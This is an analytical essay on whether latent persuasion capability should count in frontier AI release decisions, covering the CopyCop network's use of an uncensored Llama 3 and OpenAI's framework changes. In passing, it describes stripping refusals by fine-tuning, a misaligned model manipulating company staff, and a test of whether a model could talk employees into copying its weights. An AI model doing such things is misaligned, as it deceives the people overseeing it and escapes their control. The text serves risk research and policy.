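# Whether latent persuasion capability should count toward frontier AI risk thresholds and release decisions

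## Latent persuasion capability and how frontier risk thresholds work

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and many of the companies that build them have published safety frameworks. In these frameworks, developers name the abilities that would make a model dangerous, explain how they test for them, and commit to adding protections or withholding the model if it has them. Most frameworks cover biological weapons, hacking and the automation of AI research. Few cover persuasion, which means changing what people believe or do through communication, by fair or unfair means. Developers often train a model to refuse some persuasive work, such as propaganda, but other people can often remove those refusals with further training. Latent persuasion capability is the persuasive ability that a model retains despite being trained to refuse. Developers, regulators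 and researchers disagree about whether it should affect release decisions.

CopyCop, a covert Russian influence network, set up more than 300 fake news and political websites between January and September 2025 and filled many of them with news stories rewritten by a language model. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the security company Recorded Future judged that the network was likely using one of two "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, from which third parties had removed refusals that Meta had trained in. Meta had published Llama 3's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The operators ran the model on their own servers, so no AI company could see what they asked of it or cut them off.

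The evidence for this is circumstantial. Some articles still contained stray model output, including a remark about a knowledge cutoff of January 2023. The sites' alleged operator had talked in public about an "uncensored" Llama, and a television interview showed a script of his that calls software for running models locally. Recorded Future also does not document Meta's original model refusing the same work. A clearer, hypothetical case is a model that refuses to write propaganda when its developer tests it but writes it on request after a stranger retrains it. What should the developer have recorded before release?

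"The model refuses" would have been true but a poor forecast. It describes the model's propensity, which is how often it does something in ordinary use or when asked without special effort. Capability is what the model can do when someone makes a serious effort to draw it out. In the hypothetical case, the stranger removed trained restraint, meaning the refusals and other limits that training puts on a model's behaviour without removing the underlying ability. The propensity to write propaganda went from near zero to high, while the capability may hardly have changed.

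Testers measure a model's underlying capability through elicitation, the effort to bring out everything the model can do, which includes testing versions that do not refuse. Entering a request once and noting the refusal measures propensity, whereas removing the refusals and then trying better prompts and tools measures capability, or at least a lower bound on it. The altered model may be less capable than the original, though. Recorded Future notes that uncensoring can damage a model's ability to follow instructions, and the stray text on CopyCop's sites suggests that the operators struggled to get output in the format they wanted.

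Writing propaganda is also different from persuading people with it, since a clumsy fake article can be intended to manipulate readers and still change no one's opinion. Recorded Future thinks that people probably prepared the network's targeted stories, while the language model supplied bulk articles that made the sites look like working newsrooms. The case is therefore better evidence of lost restraint than of persuasive power. Not all persuasion is harmful either, as with an accurate argument for taking a vaccine. Google DeepMind and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI use a narrower label, harmful manipulation, for influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning and causes harm.

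A useful pre-release record would have listed separately how persuasive the model was with its refusals removed, how often it refused as shipped, how much work it took to remove the refusals, and who would have the access needed to remove them.

### From threat model to release decision

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one, and the frameworks differ considerably. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is convenient to follow because it lays out the whole process, including who decides. However, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising it.

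Setting a risk threshold starts with a threat model, a causal account of who would use the model, for what, and how severe harm would follow. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. In a threat model for persuasion, an AI system might write tailored political messages, an operator with enough accounts might spread them, and the messages might change the outcome of an election. Each step needs its own evidence, because even a very persuasive model does little for an operator who can't reach voters.

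The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which it commits to adding safeguards or withholding the model. OpenAI has two levels. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. "Critical" covers abilities that open up a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards at that level even during development. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose heightened risk "absent mitigation measures". Read literally, this kind of threshold describes an ability, so training a model to refuse does not bring it back below the threshold.

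In the evaluation stage, OpenAI says it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may mean building a separate variant, and gives it the best tools available. If the company plans to release the weights, its testers should also try fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. Automated tests come first, with scores set in advance to indicate that the model may have crossed a threshold, and slower work such as expert testing can follow. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capability. METR's reason for this effort is that a model trained to refuse may still have the harmful ability, available to anyone who later finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the refusal).

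If the model crosses a threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. Safeguards are all the measures that limit harm: trained restraint, input and output filters, monitoring, account bans and access limits. Trained restraint can therefore count at this stage. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can argue that malicious users cannot use the capability because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks. It can also argue that monitors will catch such users in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

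An internal Safety Advisory Group judges the remaining risk by weighing the capability, the tested strength of the safeguards, and the risk that other companies' models already create. Including other companies' models makes marginal risk part of the judgment, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. The baseline for marginal risk changes as the available models change. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, models with published weights lagged less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025.

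The last step is the release decision, which OpenAI's leadership makes after the advisory group recommends deployment, further testing of the safeguards, or other conditions. This process has consequences in practice. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and would need stronger safeguards. Two months later, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it was holding back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Other organizations often use different names for the same steps. A sample framework that METR (2025) drew mainly from the EU code uses the terms risk identification, risk analysis and risk acceptance.

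Whether latent persuasion capability should count toward a risk threshold depends on how much credit refusals should get. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, scored each category of risk before and after safeguards. Its release rule, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), allowed only models with a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below. Under a rule like that, a developer could qualify a highly persuasive model for release by training it to refuse. How well the lower score reflected the model's risk would depend on who ended up with the model.

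### Three forms of access

A hosted model runs on the developer's or a trusted partner's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. With hosted fine-tuning, the model stays on those computers, but customers can have it fine-tuned on data they submit. An open-weight release publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Hosted model with customer fine-tuning | Open weights |
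|---|---|---|---|
| Trained restraint | Holds except against jailbreaks | Customer training can weaken it | Anyone with the skill can remove it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer runs them | Developer runs them | Only if whoever runs the model wants them |
| Monitoring and account bans | Available | Available, and the developer can also inspect training data | Unavailable |
| Limits on who has access | Available | Available, including limits on who may fine-tune | Gone after publication |
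| Repair or withdrawal | Possible | Possible | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

Safeguards can fail even when the developer hosts the model. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that sophisticated attackers get past a model's safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. But a developer that hosts its model has other defenses, such as detecting and closing an account that keeps requesting political articles in the voices of invented journalists. These protections depend on keeping the weights secure, since someone who steals them is in the same position as someone who downloaded an open model. That is why frameworks pair thresholds with rules on information security.

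Developers handle customer fine-tuning in different ways. In the excerpts that METR collected, Amazon describes training its models to resist malicious fine-tuning by customers, while NVIDIA plans to limit how freely models can be fine-tuned on its own service unless safeguards are in place. OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights among the changes that can prompt a new assessment of an existing model. It also says that when it fine-tunes a model that is below the High threshold, the resulting model will ordinarily need no additional measures. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

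METR notes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer has the weights securely in its possession, so they can't be relied on for open-weight models. A lack of capability does persist after release. If a model never learned to do something well, removing its refusals won't make it good at it, though a determined user may still be able to teach it. Leaving certain material out of the training data is therefore a different kind of safeguard from training the finished model to refuse. Persuasion is hard to limit this way because it draws on ordinary skills that developers want their models to have, such as clear writing, knowledge of a subject and a sense of what the reader cares about.

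### Four ways persuasion could count

People who argue over whether persuasion should "count" may have different proposals in mind, and someone can consistently support one and oppose another.

The most demanding proposal is a threshold that blocks the release of any model above a stated level of persuasive ability until safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. OpenAI's 2023 framework had thresholds for persuasion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the Critical one, which required content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief they had reason to resist. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and now handles persuasion through other policies. A blocking threshold needs a test that tracks the feared harm, because a wrong result could hold back a useful model or allow the release of a dangerous one.

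Persuasion could instead be a tracked or research category, which the developer measures regularly without making release depend on the result. OpenAI's "Research Categories" are closer to this than its "Tracked Categories", which, despite their name, have thresholds that can block a release. For research categories, OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests, and to sharing summaries where feasible. NVIDIA's framework is also closer to this approach. METR reports that NVIDIA lists persuasion and manipulation as potential frontier risks, but does not include it among the nine companies whose frameworks set capability thresholds.

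A disclosure requirement needs less agreement about which levels of persuasion are dangerous. The developer must state publicly, or to a regulator, how it assesses persuasion and what it found, whatever the findings are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and its obligations under the EU code, partly does this. It lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, calls the company's approach to it "exploratory", sets no levels, and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Readers can at least learn from this that OpenAI has no measurement to report. The content of a disclosure matters as much as the duty to make one. A published refusal rate would be of some use to users of a hosted model, but almost none to people worried about an open-weight release.

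Finally, persuasion capability could limit how a model is released. A developer might judge a model safe enough to host and still decline to publish its weights or let customers fine-tune it. Existing frameworks allow for this. Microsoft's permits phased release, beginning with trusted users, and OpenAI's advisory group can recommend different deployment conditions instead of refusing deployment outright. The EU code asks for safeguards robust enough to withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer plans to distribute the model. The order of release matters because a company can host a model first and publish the weights a year later, but cannot publish the weights first and later restrict the model to hosted access. Such a condition would not have affected a hosted version of a model like Llama 3, but before publishing the weights, Meta would have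 had to show that the model fell short of the level of concern with its refusals removed.

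## The argument that removable restraint makes capability the measure

Developers more often test models with their refusals removed for biological weapons and hacking than for persuasion, but the reasoning is the same for any dangerous ability. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm a model makes possible depends on what a person who wants to do harm can get from it.
2. Trained restraint reduces that harm only while it holds.
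3. Some forms of access let the person remove the restraint.
4. Nobody can recall published weights.
5. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore measure what the unrestrained model can do.

Two companies that publish weights accept this conclusion, although it makes their own releases harder to justify. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which explains the company's decision to publish the model Inkling, concedes that "refusal behavior cannot be treated as a durable safeguard". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, assesses a hosted model as its provider runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place, but assesses an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning. Large-scale persuasion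 and harmful manipulation are among the risks for which the framework would suspend a release.

Their test for open weights requires more than removing refusals, because an outsider might also train the model to be more persuasive than the developer made it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that most evaluations underestimate worst-case risk, and lists testing versions without refusals as one way to reduce the error.

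Most people who download a model don't know how to retrain it, but Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip the safeguards and post the altered model for everyone else. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, conclude that the developer's evaluation covers the model it published, while the altered copies may reach users untested. The argument is weaker for customer fine-tuning, where the provider can still monitor use and ban accounts.

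The argument would lose its force if developers could build restraint that survived retraining. Researchers are working on this, but according to Tse and colleagues, a few steps of fine-tuning often undo current methods.

### A worked example

Let *c* be the harm an actor could do with the unrestrained model, and *r* the chance that the actor gets past its restraint. Monitoring, including account bans, stops a share *m* of the harm. The actor could already do an amount of harm *b* with existing tools. Then:

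added risk = max(0, *r*(1 − *m*)*c* − *b*)

The term *r*(1 − *m*)*c* is the harm the actor can expect to do with the model after accounting for restraint and monitoring. Subtracting *b* gives the harm the release adds, which is zero if existing tools already serve the actor at least as well. In the table below, *c* is 100. All the numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| Form of access | *r* | *m* | Expected harm with the model | Added risk if *b* = 20 | Added risk if *b* = 100 |
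|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Customer fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.3 | 42 | 22 | 0 |
| Open weights | 1 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 |

The model is equally capable in every row. When *b* is 20, hosting the model adds no risk, while publishing its weights adds 80. If an equally capable open model already exists, *b* rises to 100 and the added risk falls to zero for all three forms of access.

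The formula also gives the capability at which a release begins to add risk, *b*/[*r*(1 − *m*)]. With *b* at 20, this is 400 for the hosted model, about 48 with customer fine-tuning and 20 for open weights. A developer that wanted the same limit on added risk for every release would therefore need a lower capability threshold for open weights than for hosting. Tse and colleagues recommend the same thing without a formula. In Toh and Jain's more general version, risk depends on capability and the strength of the controls, which weaken as access broadens.

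The hosted model's added risk is zero only when *r* is low. If *r* is 0.5, roughly the *International AI Safety Report* estimate for sophisticated attackers, the added risk rises from 0 to 5. The formula also treats restraint and monitoring as independent, but someone who is good at jailbreaks may also be good at spreading requests across several accounts.

The argument identifies *c* as the quantity a developer should measure, but its premises do not establish how large *c* is, or that it is large enough to be catastrophic. If *c* were 15 instead of 100, even open weights would add nothing. Thinking Machines made this kind of measurement by training versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. It found, reassuringly, that they gave no new help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with open models people could already download.

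The size of *c* for persuasion is in dispute. Mowshowitz argues that it could be very large because a sufficiently persuasive model might convince people not to undo the harm. Society can correct most errors once it notices them, but this persuasion would make the error harder to notice. This is a conjecture about models far more persuasive than any he cites, though he thinks the problem would begin well below OpenAI's old Critical level.

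One developer left persuasion out of its framework, saying the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that framework 25% for how well it justified its exclusions, and said that poor understanding should lead to better risk modelling. That seems right, but it is only a reason to measure *c* and doesn't indicate what the result would be.

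### Marginal risk

The last column of the table contains the best-developed objection to restricting open models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that critics of open weights should show how much risk a release adds to what closed models, web search and other existing tools already allow. They asked critics to name the threat, describe the existing risk and defenses, give evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily new defenses could meet it, and state their assumptions. They applied this framework to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The study of disinformation was among those that gave no evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show on its own that open models increase the danger.

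The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged against what is already available. This seems reasonable, because if propagandists can already download a model that writes equally persuasive articles, withholding another one does little to stop them. For persuasion, the baseline also includes people, since campaigns have long been able to hire copywriters.

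But refusals still don't count as a safeguard when the question is marginal risk. To show that a new open model adds no risk, its developer has to compare what people can do with it once its refusals are removed with what they can already do. A refusal rate measures neither. Kapoor and colleagues themselves list the ease of fine-tuning away a model's training as a distinctive feature of open models. Their objection therefore concerns the size of *b* and doesn't weaken the argument for measuring *c*.

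The added harm also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose the only model that matches the new one is a competitor's hosted model, with the same invented values of *r* and *m* as in the table. The expected harm from actors using the competitor's model is 5, even though its unrestrained capability is 100. If they have no better tool, *b* is 5 and publishing the new model's weights adds 95. A developer that set *b* at 100 because "a competitor already has this" would be treating the competitor's model as if it were available without safeguards, when the public can only use it with them.

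Developers do not agree on a baseline for measuring marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found them comparing new models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. Two companies that report low marginal risk may therefore mean different things.

Added risk can also accumulate, because each open release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If five open releases each have a *c* that is 10 higher than the last, each one adds only 10 and might pass, but together they add 50. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically for this reason. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks and can't account for risks nobody has thought of.

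### Persuasion and general competence

A model that explains a tax form clearly, identifies what confuses the reader and picks a helpful example uses the skills of a good persuader. A persuasion threshold might therefore apply to any model that communicates well, and block or burden much useful work to prevent a small amount of harm.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, supply much of the reasoning for this objection in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. They give the example of a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The text is harmless and the model never sees the malicious attachment, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary ones too. Disinformation poses the same problem, because a propagandist can have a model summarize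 true stories and add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

The argument against relying on models to refuse raises a serious problem for any threshold that would block a release at a modest level of persuasive skill. Thinking Machines hopes that filtering the training data can remove some dangerous knowledge of biology, but a developer whose model crossed a persuasion threshold might have no way to get back under it except by making the model worse at writing.

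The same point weakens the case for crediting refusals. If the harmful request looks like an ordinary one, the actor has no restraint to get past, and *r* is close to 1 even for a hosted model. If monitoring still stopped half the harm, the hosted model's added risk in the worked example would rise from 0 to 30. Narayanan and Kapoor think monitoring can do better than refusals here, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, and sometimes at the finished campaign, while the model has to decide on each request as it arrives.

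The objection is also compatible with measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to build the most capable attacks they can as an early warning, and they single out a bot that could hold a persuasive political conversation over a long period. They would use the results to strengthen defenses outside the model, such as detecting bot accounts, instead of holding the model back. Someone who shares their view could still support a tracked category or a disclosure requirement for persuasion.

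A blocking threshold is easier to defend if it is very high. Many people write and explain well, but none of them would reach OpenAI's old Critical level. A developer could also test specifically for harmful manipulation, such as false urgency or invented evidence. That test wouldn't flag a model for explaining tax forms well, but it would miss propaganda that uses true stories. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a short reply to the essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. For persuasion, most of them probably belong in the surrounding system.

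### Reach and audience

To persuade people, a message also has to reach them, and they have to accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) accounted for both steps in comparing chatbots with ordinary campaigning. It concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democratic societies, because it was hard to get large numbers of people to talk to them.

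This is a good reason to remember that *c* stands for harm, and that a test of how far a conversation moves people's opinions measures only part of that. If a model changes the minds of 10 in every 100 people it talks to, an operator who reaches a thousand people changes 100 minds, and one who reaches a million changes 100,000. (These numbers are invented too, and the effect might not hold at that scale.) A developer that reported only the rate would reveal very little about the harm.

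But a model's reach can change after the release decision, and releasing open weights can't be undone. According to the same paper, the risk is likely to grow as more people use chatbots. A company with millions of users could build a downloaded model into its own app, and the model's developer would have no say in it. The developer therefore has to consider the audiences that future operators might have, which are much harder to estimate than the model's skill. Tse and colleagues accept that the threshold should depend on how well society can withstand the harm at the time of release, so the same model might be acceptable one year and too risky another.

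Open weights can also weaken outside defenses. People who run a model themselves can remove the hidden markers that identify text as machine-made. Tse and colleagues say this makes it harder for platforms and fact-checkers to tell synthetic disinformation from authentic content, and lowers the cost of large manipulation campaigns.

Limits on how many people an operator can reach give a developer reason to think that a persuasive model will do limited harm, but they do not justify testing the model with its refusals on, because refusals that someone has removed have no effect on how many people the operator can reach.

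### What propensity adds

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends assessing a system's dangerous capabilities, including psychological manipulation, and its propensity to use them, because the likelihood of harm depends on both. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) likewise holds that understanding both can make a risk assessment more reliable. Assessing both is plainly right for a hosted model, because its refusals stay in place for most users and how well they hold determines *r*.

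Propensity matters even more when nobody is trying to misuse the model. A companion chatbot might make a lonely user feel guilty for ending a conversation, without being told to. The formula doesn't apply here because it assumes a hostile actor, while this user is the victim and has no reason to remove the model's restraint. The risk depends on how often the model behaves this way and how much harm it does each time. Even a rate of one conversation in a thousand would mean a thousand cases in a million conversations.

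Propensity is hard to establish. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated access to dangerous tools in 5,874 scenarios and recorded whether they used them. Models often used the high-risk tools under pressure, so a low rate in a test without pressure may not hold when pressure is added. The scenarios covered hacking, self-proliferation, and biological and chemical security, so they provide no direct evidence about persuasion.

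The same difficulty appears in work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers a model that an AI company uses internally and that might try to manipulate the company's staff. The company could argue that the model would fail if it tried, which is a claim about capability, or that the model could succeed but won't try, which is a claim about propensity. The paper describes current methods of supporting the second claim as "largely insufficient". *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) suggests standardized reporting of persuasion incidents, which might eventually provide better evidence about how models behave outside tests.

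A developer that hosts its model therefore needs both measurements, and can reasonably count the model's refusals as some protection if it has tested them under attack. It can also rely on measures outside the model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists those the company would use for persuasion instead of a threshold: the Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These can lower *r* or raise *m* while OpenAI runs the model.

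## OpenAI's framework documents and the removal of persuasion

OpenAI's current measures for persuasion replaced a rule that could have blocked a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), the first version of its safety framework, made persuasion one of four tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI wanted the smallest set of "tripwires" that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, and it then thought that set had to include persuasion.

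### Persuasion in the 2023 framework

The persuasion category covered written content and live conversation, including tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). OpenAI defined a model's persuasive ability by the level of human persuasion it could match cheaply. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of work, such as a one-to-one conversation with a voter or a highly polished podcast, but a model could produce persuasion up to its own level at almost no cost.

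| Level | What the model can produce | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little effect |
| Medium | Content that matches typical human persuasion, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | It would help biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and scams, much like a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
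| High | Content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Content that could move almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest | It would be a weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

The gap between Medium and High is wide. A model that wrote more persuasively than any newspaper columnist would still be rated Medium, and OpenAI could have released it, if it fell short of someone who can change a whole country's mind. OpenAI did not define "country-wide change agent", its term for such a person, or explain how a tester would compare a model with one. It called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

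OpenAI allowed a model's release only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or lower. For the pre-mitigation score, it planned to test versions of the model without protections, including some fine-tuned for the misuse in question. In a sample scorecard, persuasion falls from Medium to Low because the mitigations reduce the model's output to the standard of a low-quality article.

The results in that scorecard are placeholders, but the tests it describes are ambitious. OpenAI imagined checking whether long-term conversation with a digital "friend" changed people's political beliefs, and whether a model could get people to donate to charity or install a browser extension. Another test was whether the model could talk OpenAI employees into copying its weights.

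The pre-mitigation score determined how securely OpenAI had to guard the weights. In the framework's first example scenario, a newly trained model scores High for persuasion before mitigations. OpenAI tightens security against people who might steal the model, likely including "foreign disinformation groups", then adds mitigations that lower the score to Medium and releases it. OpenAI therefore accepted in 2023 that someone with the weights could get around the mitigations, but it applied this reasoning only to theft. The deployment rule made no exception for published weights.

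The rule made no difference for persuasion when OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in early 2025. In the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), OpenAI rated the version without mitigations Medium for persuasion. That was already low enough for release, so OpenAI didn't need to count refusals as a safeguard. Its other models seem to have been in a similar position. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' own limitations had until then made it confident they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, which had included persuasion throughout.

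### The April 2025 revision

OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 on 15 April 2025. The new version's tracked categories were biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which had been part of model autonomy. Nuclear and radiological threats and the rest of model autonomy moved to the new Research Categories. Persuasion was the only one of the four original categories that OpenAI removed from the framework entirely.

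A higher bar for severity doesn't explain the change. The beta had the same financial threshold as version 2, and referred to the severe harm or death of "many individuals" where version 2 refers to thousands of people. What was new was a list of five criteria, partly inspired by Meta's framework, and a capability had to create a risk that met all of them before OpenAI would track it:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
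2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track" the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm that meets the definition.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. OpenAI specifies that "the same" includes the scale, the cost and the kind of actor.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

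OpenAI then states that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion," but doesn't say which criteria they fail. Its stated reason is that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", which is not one of the five criteria. OpenAI explained its other decisions more fully. It called self-improvement a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk, and moved nuclear threats partly because classified information and the difficulty of getting fissile material make them hard to study and carry out.

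### How persuasion fares against the five criteria

Persuasion probably meets the plausibility criterion, which requires only an identifiable path to harm. OpenAI had identified some such paths in 2023, including election interference and the theft of secrets. Someone could also use a persuasive model to discourage vaccination during an epidemic, which might kill thousands of people. Such paths have many steps, any of which could fail, but so does the path to a biological attack. A novice with instructions for a weapon would still have to obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and release the agent.

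Measurability is a bigger problem. Researchers can ask people what they believe before and after they talk to a model, but a change in their answers may not last or affect what they do. Nobody could ethically test this by letting a model try to swing a real election. One argument for tracking persuasion anyway is that OpenAI's biology tests are also indirect. They check whether a model can help with tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work, because testers can't have anyone make a weapon. But those tests are more clearly related to the harm. A novice who can't get the laboratory process to work doesn't have a weapon, whereas a propagandist with a mediocre model might make up for its weakness by publishing more. A low score for persuasion would therefore be less reassuring than a low score for biology.

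OpenAI's severity criterion counts only mass casualties or enormous economic losses. People who worry about AI persuasion often worry about democracy, and a manipulated election has no death toll or obvious dollar value. A model could therefore determine who governs a country without meeting the criterion. Advocates of a persuasion threshold can point to events that would qualify, such as an epidemic made worse by vaccine refusal or a bank run started by convincing rumors. These are conjectures, and OpenAI could reasonably doubt that a more persuasive model would make much difference to them. Still, failing to meet the criterion does not make election manipulation harmless.

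OpenAI's wording makes it difficult to argue that AI persuasion isn't net new just because propaganda and fraud existed long before 2021. If a small group could hold a million individually tailored conversations for a few thousand dollars, it would be doing something that previously required a large organization, so both the cost and the kind of actor would be new. OpenAI's 2023 definition addressed this change, since it measured how much human persuasion a model could make nearly free. Someone who thinks persuasion fails the fourth criterion has to argue that cheap conversations would only produce results that campaigns could already buy.

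The fifth criterion favors excluding persuasion in most cases, because opinions usually change slowly, journalists can correct false stories, and voters get another chance at the next election. But harm can meet the criterion by being either instantaneous or irremediable, and some harm from persuasion could be irremediable. A government that came to power through manipulation might rig the next election, and deaths from an avoidable epidemic can't be reversed. OpenAI tracked self-improvement on the grounds that its harm was "potentially" irremediable. By that standard, persuasion at the old Critical level could also meet the criterion.

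OpenAI may have meant its remark about societal solutions as an answer to this criterion, because harm that society can repair isn't irremediable. Its examples are its work with C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where digital media came from, and its support for state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California. These could help people recognize a synthetic image, but they would do little for someone who knows they are talking to a chatbot and still finds it convincing.

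Measurability and severity seem to be the best grounds for excluding persuasion, and the claim that it isn't net new seems to be the worst. OpenAI may have had other reasons. Because it didn't name the criteria it relied on, outsiders can't tell what evidence would change its mind. For example, a better test of persuasion would matter a lot if OpenAI excluded persuasion because it was hard to measure, but hardly at all if the reason was that the harm wasn't severe enough.

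### Exclusion from the Research Categories

Failing the criteria does not explain why OpenAI also left persuasion out of the Research Categories, which it created for capabilities that fail one or more of the criteria but still have "the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm". Some capabilities are included because they cannot yet be measured rigorously, so persuasion would have belonged there if it was too hard to measure.

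Including persuasion would have required relatively little of OpenAI, because no model would have needed to pass a persuasion test before release. OpenAI says it continues to study its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being, but it does not promise to publish the results or to have its Safety Advisory Group review them.

Parts of the old persuasion category survived under other names. One Research Category, long-range autonomy, covers a model that carries out a long operation such as a cyberattack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Another, undermining safeguards, covers a model that deceives the people overseeing it. The framework therefore still covers persuasion that a model uses as a step toward another harm, but not people's use of a model to persuade large numbers of others.

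The removal also ended reporting and security requirements, which attract less attention than thresholds. Version 2 commits OpenAI to publishing test results for each tracked category when it makes a major release. Persuasion is no longer a tracked category, so the framework stopped requiring persuasion results starting with o3, the first model released under version 2. A High persuasion score would have required tighter security under the beta, but it no longer does.

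OpenAI also allows itself to relax its safeguards in a tracked category if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first satisfy itself that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions don't apply to persuasion, which is no longer a tracked category, so the framework wouldn't require OpenAI to announce it if it weakened its protections there.

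### Two standards for removable restraint

In version 2, OpenAI stopped testing persuasion under the framework but became stricter about refusals in general. It tests tracked capabilities with refusals removed, and with fine-tuning before an open-weight release. It also dropped the beta's post-mitigation score, calling it "flawed" to rerun capability tests on a model with safeguards. Instead, it assesses the capability first and then how well each safeguard works. This is close to the argument that a developer should not treat refusals as a reduction in capability.

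For persuasion, OpenAI relies on the Model Spec, usage rules and misuse investigations, without first establishing how persuasive the model is when it doesn't refuse. Most of these measures stop working once the weights are public. OpenAI's investigators might still identify an influence campaign from the websites it leaves behind, as Recorded Future did with CopyCop, but they couldn't cut off its access to the model. The state legislation that OpenAI supports would apply no matter who runs the model, but a Florida law is unlikely to deter a covert network in Russia.

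OpenAI's position is formally consistent, since it promises its stricter tests only for capabilities it tracks. In April 2025 a defender could also have argued that the difference in testing was mostly theoretical because the company's leading models were hosted. The difference began to matter in practice later that year, when OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models. A company that thinks fine-tuning can reveal hidden ability in biology has no obvious reason to think it can't do so in persuasion. It could argue only that the revealed ability does too little harm to matter, and it would need to measure that harm to support the argument.

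### Reactions to the decision

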